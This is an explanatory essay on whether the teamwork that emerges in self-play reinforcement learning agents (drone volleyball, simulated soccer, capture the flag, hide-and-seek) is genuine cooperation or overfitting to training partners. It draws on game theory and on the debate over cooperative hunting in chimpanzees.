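# Emergent teamwork in self-play agents: cooperation or exploitation of training partners?

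## What are self-play agents, and what is in dispute about their teamwork?

In self-play, a computer program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method with strategies in Go, chess and poker that surpass human expertise. Researchers have since applied self-play to team games, where several players on the same side learn together. In some of these games, teammates have divided up the work in ways that no programmer specified.

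*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of three simulated drones learned to switch between passing and attacking during play in the last stage of training. The rules did not require the drones to rotate positions, and the reward contained no bonus for switching roles. The trained teams won an average of 82.9% of their matches against five comparison opponents.

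A high win rate does not establish whether the drones have learned to work as a team, with one taking over another's job when the rally requires it. The switching may instead be a trick that works only against the opponents they met in training, or only among drones that learned it together.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, and in current systems this rule is usually a neural network. The environment also returns a number, the reward, which tells the learning algorithm how well things are going. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes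 the goal as the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards R over the states s and actions a of an episode:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \mid s_0\right]$$

A volleyball team might receive +1 for winning a rally and −1 for losing it. Designers often add smaller rewards for useful steps, such as touching the ball. These rewards don't specify where each player should stand or who should cover for whom. If a division of labour appears during training, that is because it raised the total reward, or at least did not lower it.

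Matters get harder when several agents act at once, since each of them is part of the environment of all the others. Murphy gives the formula for what one agent, i, faces. The chance that its action leads from state s to a new state s′ is an average over everything the other agents might do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

The symbol $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents, and each $\pi_j$ is the policy of one of them. Most of the dispute about emergent teamwork stems from the product of these policies in the formula, because replacing the other agents changes what the same action leads to. A policy trained with one group of partners is therefore not guaranteed to work well with another.

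### Self-play, populations and baselines

In the simplest kind of self-play, one policy plays both sides. Murphy illustrates this with chess, where a position can be described as a pair (x, y), with x listing the player's own pieces and y the opponent's. Swapping x and y lets the same network choose the opponent's moves. The problem then looks like ordinary single-agent learning, except that the opponent improves whenever the learner does.

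An agent that meets only its latest copy may become too specialised, so developers usually keep older versions as well. The set of policies that train with and against one another is the population. Zhang and colleagues, in the survey, describe a general cycle for games in which all sides have the same options:

1. The algorithm starts a new policy and trains it against opponents sampled from the population.
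2. The new policy joins the population.
3. The algorithm evaluates the members of the enlarged population and recalculates how often each should serve as an opponent in the next round.

The term self-play also covers training in which an agent's partners are other policies that learn alongside it. Because these partners come from the same training process, and the group's habits have not been tested with outside partners, the agents' apparent teamwork may rely on tricks that work only within the group.

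Researchers can test an agent with an outsider by using a fixed baseline, an opponent or teammate whose policy does not change in response to the agent. The baseline may be a set of hand-written rules or a network that finished training earlier. Because its policy stays the same, researchers can compare several agents against it, but it cannot adapt to exploit an agent's weaknesses.

Role switching means that teammates exchange jobs during play. A team in which one drone always sets and another always attacks has specialised roles but does not switch them. The drones would switch roles if the setter attacked and the usual attacker dropped back to receive the next ball. This definition is based only on what an observer sees, so it leaves open whether the second drone moved in response to the first or both followed a routine triggered by the ball's position, regardless of what the other did.

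### Whose interests agree with whose

Whether cooperation is possible in a game depends on how the agents' rewards relate. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, distinguish three cases. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive or zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so one side gains what the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

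The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of mixed motives. In Murphy's version, the police question two prisoners separately. Each serves one year if both stay silent and three years if both inform on each other. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both inform.

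A team sport combines the other two cases because it is cooperative within a team and zero-sum between teams, provided that teammates share one reward. Du and colleagues classify such contests as mixed, which is correct for all the players taken together. But any two players have either identical or directly opposed interests, so no pair is in the prisoners' position. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), cooperation is possible in principle under common interests and under mixed motives, and impossible only where interests purely conflict. In drone volleyball, then, any cooperation has to be among the three drones on the same side of the net.

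### Best responses and equilibria

Two ideas from game theory help explain what it means for a policy to be good only against certain opponents. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given set of other policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Murphy imagines an opponent who has played rock 60% of the time. Suppose that this opponent splits the remaining 40% evenly between paper and scissors. The expected scores are then:

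| Choice | Against rock (60%) | Against paper (20%) | Against scissors (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.4 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which wins 60% of the rounds against this opponent and loses 20%. The same policy loses every round against someone who always plays scissors, so the 60% win rate measures how well the policy fits this opponent, not general skill.

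The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. Every choice against such a player has an expected score of zero, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. No opponent can beat the equilibrium player on average, but it earns less than a player who chooses paper would against an opponent who favors rock.

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper does not beat scissors. Physical games can have some of the same structure. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, the win rates between policies were non-monotonic, meaning that the policies did not rank neatly from weakest to strongest. *ShuttleArena* concludes that self-play agents in racket sports should be evaluated on their behaviour as well as their results.

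Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. Murphy notes that it provably converges to one in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, where players take turns and see the whole board. In other games it can cycle between strategies and produce policies that are "easily exploited". Drones on both sides of a volleyball net move at the same time, so the convergence guarantee does not cover them.

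A different problem with equilibria among teammates is that there may be several. When a ball drops midway between two players on the same side, either the left player or the right player can take it. Both arrangements work equally well, and neither player gains by departing alone from the one in place. If each player follows a different arrangement, they collide or the ball hits the floor. Such an arrangement is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if all teammates follow it. Two separate training runs may produce different conventions without either being a mistake.

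### Teammates and opponents as training partners

A training partner is any policy that an agent trained with, whether as a teammate or an opponent. A test has to distinguish the two, because the agent must coordinate with a teammate but beat an opponent, which may also be trying to beat it.

Teammates and opponents are easy to confuse in self-play because the same network or population often supplies both, but their roles in training can differ a good deal. In the volleyball study, Zhang and colleagues trained one team of three drones at a time against a frozen opponent. The three drones improved together and could form habits that suited all of them. They could also adapt to the opponent's habits, while the opponent could not adapt to theirs during that round.

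Whether self-play agents work with new partners is therefore two questions, whether a team depends on its training opponents and whether a player depends on its training teammates. Researchers test the first by keeping the team intact and changing the opponents. They test the second by replacing a teammate and, as far as possible, keeping the opponents the same. The two tests can give different results. One team may play well against every opponent but fail when a single newcomer joins it, while another may play well with newcomers but owe all its victories to one flaw in the opponents it trained against.

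### Three meanings of exploitation

Someone who describes emergent teamwork as exploitation may have any of these in mind:

1. A team uses a weakness peculiar to the opponents it trained against.
2. An agent relies on habits peculiar to the teammates it trained with.
3. An agent gains at a teammate's expense.

A team can exploit an opponent's weakness and still be coordinating. Suppose the training opponents always leave the back left corner open. A team might learn to send one drone up as a decoy while another drops the ball into that corner. The tactic would fail against a side that guards the corner, but it would still take two drones acting together to carry it out. Human teams study their next opponents for such gaps, and nobody thinks this makes their passing fake. So when a tactic fails against new opponents, we learn that the advantage was narrow, but very little about whether the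 teammates were coordinating. Success against every opponent does not settle that question either, because three players who each guard a third of the court and ignore one another may be hard to beat.

Reliance on familiar teammates is a more direct threat to the claim of teamwork. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier findings that agents with a 100% win rate in self-play could fall to 0% when paired with teammates they had never met. Such agents have learned a routine that works only with familiar partners. Self-play does not always lead to this, however. The study tested independent PPO, in which each agent updates its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. In the game it used, these agents coped with new teammates about as well as agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners. Finding out whether a given team has the problem therefore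 requires testing that team.

"Exploitation" is also a slightly odd word for this kind of reliance, because no one is worse off for it. Two players who always let the left one take the middle ball are coordinating well, but they can't coordinate with a player who learned the opposite rule. Du and colleagues include flexibility towards unfamiliar conventions among the skills an agent needs to cooperate with strangers.

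In ordinary speech, exploitation means gaining by making a teammate worse off, which requires teammates whose rewards can differ. A footballer with a bonus for each goal, for example, may shoot when a pass would have served the team better. When all teammates receive the same reward, any action that raises one player's reward raises everyone's equally, so no player can gain from another's loss. Du and colleagues point out that a single shared reward cannot be used to tell the agent whose action earned it from an agent that was acting unhelpfully. The unhelpful agent gets the same reward as the rest, but it doesn't gain by making them worse off, because if its idleness loses the team a point, it loses that point too.

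## How can self-play produce teamwork that nobody programmed?

In self-play, teammates learn to divide the work through trial and error over a very large number of matches. The learning algorithm makes actions that came before a good result slightly more likely in the next match, whether or not they look like teamwork.

### The training loop

Most systems for team self-play repeat four steps:

1. The algorithm picks the players for a match, both teammates and opponents, from the policies it has available.
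2. The agents play, and the algorithm records what each one observed, what it did and what reward followed.
3. The algorithm adjusts each learning policy so that actions with better results than expected become more probable.
4. The adjusted policies return to the pool, and the loop starts again.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, give a formula for the goal of the third step. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and trained agents to play simulated soccer, two against two. Write $J^i(\pi; \pi_{\setminus i})$ for the total reward that a policy π can expect when it controls player i and the other three players follow the policies $\pi_{\setminus i}$. Training tries to raise the average of this quantity over the four player slots and over random draws of the other players from the population $\mathcal{P}$:

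$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\setminus i} \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J^i(\pi; \pi_{\setminus i})\right]\right]$$

Passing or covering for a teammate raises the training objective J only if it brings in more reward with and against the particular policies in the population.

Systems differ most in how they pick the players. In the simplest arrangement, one side keeps its policy fixed while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. Agents trained this way become too specialised and forget how to beat earlier opponents, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Fictitious self-play reduces both problems by drawing opponents from all past versions, but many of these are too weak or too strong to be useful practice. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore draws the more challenging ones more often.

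### Two teammates and one ball

An invented example shows how self-play can produce a division of labour. Two identical teammates must each decide whether to chase a loose ball or hold back. If both chase, they get in each other's way, and if neither does, the opponents usually reach the ball first.

| Who chases | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 |
| Exactly one | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

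Suppose first that each player chases with probability p, independently of the other. The team's chance of scoring is then:

$$0.3p^2 + 0.6 \cdot 2p(1-p) + 0.1(1-p)^2 = 0.1 + p - 0.8p^2$$

The best value of p is 0.625, which gives a chance of about 0.41. Even then, both players chase 39% of the time and neither does 14% of the time.

The rule "the nearer one chases" raises the chance to 0.6. Both players can follow it with the same policy and no messages, as long as each can see the ball and the other player. When the ball rolls from one player's side to the other's, the chaser and the supporter swap jobs, which an observer would call role switching even though nobody programmed it.

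It remains to explain how training could find the rule. Let a be the probability that a player chases when it is nearer to the ball, and b the probability when it is farther away. The team's chance of scoring becomes:

$$0.1 + 0.5(a + b) - 0.8ab$$

When a and b are both 0.625, neither player gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, though a poor one. If random variation in training then moves a to 0.725 and b to 0.525, the chance of scoring rises slightly, from 0.4125 to 0.4205. More importantly, the nearer player now does 0.08 better by chasing than by holding back, while the farther player does 0.08 worse. The next update therefore raises a and lowers b, which strengthens both incentives. This continues until a reaches 1 and b reaches 0.

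If the first random change had gone the other way, the same arithmetic would have led to "the farther one chases", which also scores 0.6 in this example. Both rules are conventions, but "the nearer one chases" would work better in a real game because the nearer player gets to the ball sooner.

Distance to the ball also explains why a team might switch roles instead of giving each player a permanent one. Suppose a lone chaser scores with probability 0.6 if it is the nearer player and 0.5 if it is the farther one. A team whose permanent chaser is nearer half the time scores with probability 0.55, compared with 0.6 if the players switch so that the nearer one always chases. Training that rewards only goals can therefore favor switching.

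Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their choices on a common signal and none gains by ignoring it. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two drivers at a crossing who can each go or wait. If the drivers randomise independently at equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11, so both wait in 100 cases out of 121 and they crash in one. Using a coin flip to decide which driver goes and which waits avoids both outcomes. On the soccer field, the position of the ball can replace the coin. The players still need to interpret the signal in the same way, and in self-play they learn to do so through their shared training.

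Training doesn't always produce this kind of teamwork. Passing is harder to discover than chasing because one agent has to learn to put an object where a teammate can use it, and the teammate has to learn to fetch it. Either change alone may earn no reward. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tests this on a small scale with three agents in Overcooked, a cooking game. Two standard algorithms for cooperative agents, MAPPO and HAPPO, earned 68% and 63% less reward than a simple hand-written passing rule. The test used one kitchen layout, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often a shared reward fails to produce teamwork.

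### Population-based training in simulated soccer

Goals are rare when players move at random, so the learning algorithm gets little feedback. Liu and colleagues therefore added two rewards that an agent could earn all the time, one for moving towards the ball and one for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. These shaping rewards speed up early learning but can also make the final behaviour worse. If two teammates are each rewarded for running at the ball, they will both chase it, as in the 0.3 case in the example above.

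Their solution was to let the weights of the rewards change during training. An agent's internal reward is a weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_j \alpha_j r_j,$$

where the $r_j$ are the rewards for scoring, conceding, running at the ball and moving it towards goal, and the $\alpha_j$ are the weights. Each agent in a population of 32 had its own weights. For every match, the program drew four agents at random, so an agent's teammate in one match could be its opponent in the next.

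Population-based training adds a second, slower loop around the ordinary one:

1. Match results update each agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. The ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$ of two agents predict how often i beats j:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

2. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another one chosen at random. If the agent's predicted win rate is below 0.47, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 rating points, it receives a copy of the stronger agent's network.
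3. The agent also takes over each of the stronger agent's settings, such as its reward weights, with probability one half.
4. Each setting then has a 10% chance of a random change, on a scale of 20%. The agent trains for a while before the program can select it again.

The inner loop maximises the internal reward, while the outer loop keeps whatever wins matches, so weights that produced a lot of running and few wins tended to disappear. The relative importance of running at the ball fell quickly. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero at first and grew again late in training, as the agents learned to score before they learned to defend. Their play changed from random movement to ball-chasing and later to long passes between teammates.

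Drawing teammates at random should also discourage habits that work with only one partner. But the 32 agents offer less protection than they would if they were independent, because an agent that copies another's network also copies its conventions. After many rounds of copying, a new teammate may be closely related to the old one. Liu and colleagues concluded that their training population was less diverse than the teams they used for evaluation.

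### Capture the flag

The soccer study built on earlier work at DeepMind. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry off each other's flag on a randomly generated map, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. Each agent saw only the screen image from its own position and could not communicate outside the game.

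As in the soccer study, agents evolved their own reward weights, here for 13 kinds of scoring event. The program tended to match players of similar skill, so that the outcome was uncertain enough to learn from. A comparison agent trained in plain self-play, with only the final result as its reward, learned nothing.

The agents' behaviour changed over 450,000 training games. Midway through, they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag. Later they mostly stopped doing this and defended their home base more often. A spectator would probably have seen following the flag carrier as teamwork, so how cooperative a behaviour looks is evidently a poor guide to how much it helps a team win.

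Jaderberg and colleagues also mixed agents with human players they had never played with before. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. That may be right, but a strong player can also improve a team's results without adjusting to its partner.

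The agents also had weaknesses as opponents. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. When the map changed with every game, the same testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The agents were therefore very strong across the range of maps that training had prepared them for, but opponents with time to study them on one map could exploit their fixed habits.

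### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also advance teamwork by making old solutions fail. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues showed this at OpenAI in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), using a game of hide-and-seek between teams of one to three agents. The hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The area contained boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

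No reward depended on touching an object, but the agents began to use them all the same:

- After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes.
- Some 75 million games later, the seekers used ramps to climb in.
- Within another 10 million games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.
- After 380 million games in total, the seekers found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

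Each discovery changed which skills the other team needed. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum because the competing agents create new tasks for one another without a designer planning them.

The hiders often divided the work, each bringing a box to the shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These figures are modest evidence of coordination, since two hiders who ignored each other might also lock more boxes than one. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues recorded one hider pulling the ramp indoors while another dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. This is closer to what people mean by teamwork, but it is one recorded game.

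### Policy-space response oracles

An arms race can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors trains only against its latest predecessor. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never becomes harder to beat.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that can avoid such cycles, called policy-space response oracles. An oracle, in this context, is a procedure that finds a best response, or something close to it. With a Nash equilibrium as the mixture of opponents, the method works as follows:

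1. Freeze the policies in the population and play them against one another to fill a table of average results.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy is a single move, and compute its equilibrium. The result is a mixture, which is a probability for each policy.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population, play the missing matches and return to the second step.

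In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the population, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. Once the population contains all three, their equilibrium mixture is also the equilibrium of the full game, and the loop has no strategies left to add.

Other mixtures reproduce more familiar methods. If the newest frozen policy gets all the weight, the agent responds only to its latest opponent. Equal weight on every earlier policy gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that an equilibrium mixture also has drawbacks. In games with more than two players, or where interests are not strictly opposed, agents can overfit to one equilibrium. Even in zero-sum games, agents may never practise situations that no equilibrium policy reaches. The researchers therefore give every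 policy in the population some minimum chance of selection.

Marris and colleagues note that the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, zero-sum games. A contest between two teams can take this form if each team counts as one player. This also keeps the table small, since two teams with ten policies each need a hundred entries, while six separate players with ten policies each would need a million.

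Zhang and colleagues took this approach to drone volleyball in 2025. To train the high-level strategy, they had each new candidate play against frozen opponents drawn from the equilibrium mixture of the population so far. A candidate joined the population when its win rate passed a threshold or its training time ran out. The guarantee applies only loosely, because reinforcement learning finds approximate best responses and a bonus for hitting the ball meant that the two teams' rewards did not exactly cancel out.

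The method varies only the opponents. The three drones on a team always trained together, so the mixture of opponents did not prepare a drone to work with a new teammate.

### Who learns and who decides

All these systems produced behaviour that looks like teamwork, but they differ in how separate the teammates really are.

| Arrangement | During training | During play | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
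| Independent learners | Each agent learns from its own experience | Each agent acts on its own observations | Soccer, capture the flag |
| Centralised training | The algorithm uses information that no single player has | Each agent acts on its own observations | Hide-and-seek |
| Centralised controller | One policy learns for the whole team | One policy chooses for every player | High-level strategy in drone volleyball |

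In hide-and-seek, the extra information went into a value function, a network that estimates future reward and is needed only during training. Its input covered the whole area, including objects hidden from the agent. When the value function was limited to the agent's own view, training with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond the stage where seekers use ramps. The agents also shared one network, but each ran its own copy on its own observations, so there was no centralised controller.

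The volleyball strategy is a single network that receives the state of all six drones and has three outputs, one for each drone on its team. Whenever a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net, the network assigns each of its three drones a skill, such as passing or attacking. Separate low-level policies then fly the drones.

In the ball-chasing example, independent teammates reach 0.6 only if they respond to a common cue in compatible ways. A centralised controller needs no such convention because it decides for both players, and can send one and hold back the other. To a spectator, both teams would appear to switch roles in the same way.

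Central learning does not necessarily improve coordination. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple hunting game with two predators and two prey on a grid. Some predators learned separately, and others learned a joint table with a value for every combination of the team's actions. When each predator chose its own move, those with the joint table coordinated no more than the separate learners. When both carried out the best joint action, as under a centralised controller, capture time fell by 42% in one setting on the smaller grid. This change did not help in any setting on the larger grid, where in most cases the predators had never tried the best joint action during training. One predator could catch prey alone in this game, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require two.

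### The same pressure produces teamwork and tricks

In the ball-chasing example, the chance of scoring depends on who is defending. Suppose the current opponents get confused whenever two players run at them, so that chasing the ball together gives a 0.7 chance of scoring. Training will then remove the division of labour and send both players after every ball. Against opponents who don't get confused, the same policy has a 0.3 chance of scoring.

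Role switching could be a trick of this kind. If the opponents always mark whichever player chased the ball last, a team can gain by switching chasers every time, even when the same player is always nearer. Switching for this reason no longer helps against a team that marks by area.

Baker and colleagues observed unprogrammed teamwork in a variant of hide-and-seek in which three hiders protected food from two seekers. They had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move. The third followed at a distance, then quickly closed the trap with a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The plan relied on close coordination among the hiders and on opponents who could not move.

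Agents can adapt to their teammates just as narrowly. Lanctot and colleagues found that independent learners overfit to the policies they train with, and introduced a measure of this effect, joint-policy correlation. Liu and colleagues found that soccer agents with a memory of the match did worse than agents without one against teams from outside their population, and suspected similar overfitting. Memory lets a policy adjust to the players around it, but in training those players all come from the same population.

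Training does not distinguish between a rule that would work against any opponent and one that works only against the current opponents. Both raise J by the same amount if they earn the same reward in the matches the agents actually play.

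## What would make such teamwork cooperation rather than exploitation?

Training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, so learning to switch roles does not show whether two agents are cooperating. That depends partly on what cooperation is, which animal researchers have debated for decades. Hirata, Morimura and Fuwa (2010) point out that cooperation can be defined by costs and benefits, by motives or by behaviour. They choose behaviour, and count two individuals as cooperating when they act together to reach a common goal. Other researchers use weaker definitions, or much stronger ones.

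### The payoff account

Evolutionary biologists usually define cooperation by its effects. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, call a behaviour cooperative if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but producing it is not cooperation because natural selection did not favour it for helping beetles. Similarly, two species of bacteria may live on each other's waste without cooperating. If one species evolved to produce more waste because feeding the other brought it more food in return, West and colleagues would call the extra production cooperation.

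Their definition covers behaviour that helps another, whether it also benefits the actor (mutual benefit) or leaves the actor worse off (altruism). It does not mention motives or understanding, so we can apply it to trained agents, with training in place of natural selection. If a drone's dropping back from the net raised the team's reward during training because it gave a teammate room to attack, the move is cooperative under this definition. If it raised the reward only because many balls land at the back, any benefit to the teammate is a by-product.

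When teammates share one reward, their scores cannot show whether a move is cooperation or exploitation. Researchers have to find out how the move raised the reward, for example by checking whether it still does so when the teammate does not use the extra room the move creates.

### The responsiveness account

On the responsiveness account, parties cooperate when each adjusts to what the other does. Boesch (2002), in *Cooperative Hunting Roles among Tai Chimpanzees*, grades group action by how closely individuals fit their actions together:

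- **Similarity:** they do similar things to accomplish the task.
- **Synchrony:** they coordinate their actions in time.
- **Coordination:** they coordinate in space as well as in time.
- **Collaboration:** they take different roles that complement each other.

Captive capuchin monkeys have solved a two-player task without adjusting to each other. According to Boesch, they learned the task individually and performed it so often that two sometimes happened to do it at once, which solved it. Observers never saw one wait for a partner, but anyone who counted only the successes would have mistaken this for teamwork.

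Responsiveness isn't enough for cooperation, though, because opponents respond to each other too. A volleyball player at the net watches the opposing attacker and jumps when the attacker jumps. Cooperation therefore also requires a common goal or, for trained agents, rewards that rise together.

### The shared-intention account

The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a more demanding account of cooperation in 1992. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The parties must also intend to act through individual plans that fit together.

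Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, adapted this account to the study of children and apes. In their example, a child and an adult build a tower of blocks. The child may ignore the adult and just add blocks. She may take turns, which makes her responsive but does not yet give the two a shared goal. Or both may have the goal of building the tower together. Wanting the same result isn't enough for a shared goal, since two people who both want a box open may compete to open it first.

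*Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* (2023) objects that such conditions are sufficient for a shared intention but not necessary. Suppose two people plan to meet at a train station, and one brings a child who knows only that she should follow her parent. The child seems to take part in the plan without understanding all of it. If so, an agent might take part in teamwork without representing the whole plan.

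### The dispute over chimpanzee hunting

Group hunting by chimpanzees is the closest precedent for the dispute about self-play agents, because observers see what looks like a division of labour and cannot ask the participants about it. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire hunt red colobus monkeys, which are much lighter than they are and can escape onto thin branches high in the trees. Boesch describes four roles:

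- A **driver** follows the monkeys and keeps them moving in one direction.
- A **blocker** climbs a tree to close off an escape route.
- A **chaser** tries to catch a monkey by rapid pursuit.
- An **ambusher** climbs ahead of the monkeys, out of sight, and rushes at them when they arrive.

He classed 211 of 274 group hunts at Taï (77%) as collaborative. Every male hunter performed all four roles at some point, and some changed roles during a hunt.

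Tomasello and colleagues see no joint plan in this. In their view, each hunter "simply assesses the state of the chase" from moment to moment and does what is best for itself. A blocker may just be a chimpanzee waiting where a monkey fleeing another hunter is likely to turn up. This also explains the role switching, because the best place to wait changes as the monkeys move.

Boesch replied to Tomasello and colleagues in a commentary printed with their article. Drivers made only 1% of the captures and ambushers 11%, while chimpanzees that followed the hunt from the ground made 81%. Drivers received about a third as much meat as the chimpanzees that made the capture. He argued that selfish hunters should wait on the ground or lie in ambush, and that group hunting would then become rare. Yet Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year. He compared the drivers to soccer defenders, who seldom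 score but whose team would lose without them.

These figures are evidence against the simplest selfish explanation, but they are averages. As with the two players and the loose ball, a chimpanzee benefits from holding back only if another one acts. If it sees no other chimpanzee driving, it may get more meat by driving than by waiting for a hunt that never starts. To rule out self-interest, Boesch would need to show that individual drivers could have got more meat in another role at that moment.

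Evidence on how chimpanzees divide the meat is mixed. Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, found that hunters were more likely than bystanders to receive meat, regardless of how much they begged, and concluded that the hunting is cooperative. John, Duguid and colleagues (2019), in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, tested captive chimpanzees in groups of three. Helping to obtain the food made no difference to how much a chimpanzee got from the one that held it. Being close to the food at the time mattered most. If wild hunters do get a share for helping, then driving the prey benefits the driver because it helps another chimpanzee make the catch. That would count as cooperation on the payoff account, but it wouldn't show that the hunters share an intention.

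The disagreement may also arise partly because the researchers studied different chimpanzees. Arizona State University's *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015) describes research at Gombe in Tanzania and Kanyawara in Uganda on "impact hunters", chimpanzees whose participation sets off group hunts. Hunting rates fell after these individuals died or stopped hunting. The researchers concluded that each chimpanzee hunts for itself and that its attempts incidentally benefit others. Boesch also found collaboration uncommon at Gombe, counting it in 6 of 31 group hunts, so this result does not refute his account of Taï.

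Role switching, at any rate, cannot settle the dispute. Both sides can explain it, and the same holds for drones.

### Why role reversal and helping serve as tests

Tomasello and colleagues look for behaviour that a shared plan would make possible but merely reacting to a partner would not. If one person holds a box steady while another cuts it open, each has to choose an action that fits the other's. They argue that each partner must therefore represent both roles in a single "bird's-eye view". Someone who does so should be able to swap roles and help when the partner falters, whereas merely reacting to the partner's movements need not involve understanding the partner's job.

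In one experiment, an adult held out a basket and a child put a toy into it. The adult then gave the child the basket and kept the toy. Some 12-month-olds, and more 18-month-olds, held out the basket and looked at the adult in anticipation. In another study, when an adult stopped playing a game, infants from about 14 months sometimes took the adult's turn as well as their own.

*Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) describes a study in which an adult worked on a series of tasks with children aged 18 and 24 months and with three young chimpanzees raised by humans, and stopped at a set point. The children encouraged him to rejoin, but the chimpanzees never did and mostly tried to solve the task alone.

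Three chimpanzees working with a human partner are weak evidence for a claim about the species, and results are more mixed when chimpanzees work with each other. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* (2022) reviews experiments in which two chimpanzees could each settle for poor food alone or get better food together. Some left the safe option first, waited for the other, and clapped or stamped if it was slow to follow. However, *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022) reports that when the food is the same, chimpanzees choose equally often between working alone and working with a partner, whereas children prefer to work together. Chimpanzees clearly respond to partners and make use of them, but there is less evidence that they are committed to doing things together.

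Role reversal is a much weaker test for self-play agents than for infants. A child who has played one role a few times and then takes the other has probably understood something about both, but a policy that has played both in millions of matches can perform either without relating them. The same doubt applies to the Taï hunters, who start hunting monkeys at about age 10 and, according to Boesch, need about 20 years of practice to perform the harder roles reliably. A fairer test for agents would be to train a policy in only one role and then put it in the other.

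Helping is more informative, as long as the teammate fails in a way that did not occur in training. Otherwise, the agent may have learned a separate routine for that kind of failure.

### Separate policies, copies and a single controller

Suppose the setter in a drone team goes up to attack and the usual attacker drops back to receive. If each drone has its own policy, all three accounts apply fairly easily. On the payoff account, the switch is cooperative if training kept it partly because of what it allowed the teammate to do. On the responsiveness account, the setter's move must depend on the attacker's, so that the setter would have stayed back if the attacker had stayed up. The shared-intention account also requires commitment. Researchers can check whether a neural network behaves as a committed partner would, even if they doubt that it has intentions in Bratman's sense.

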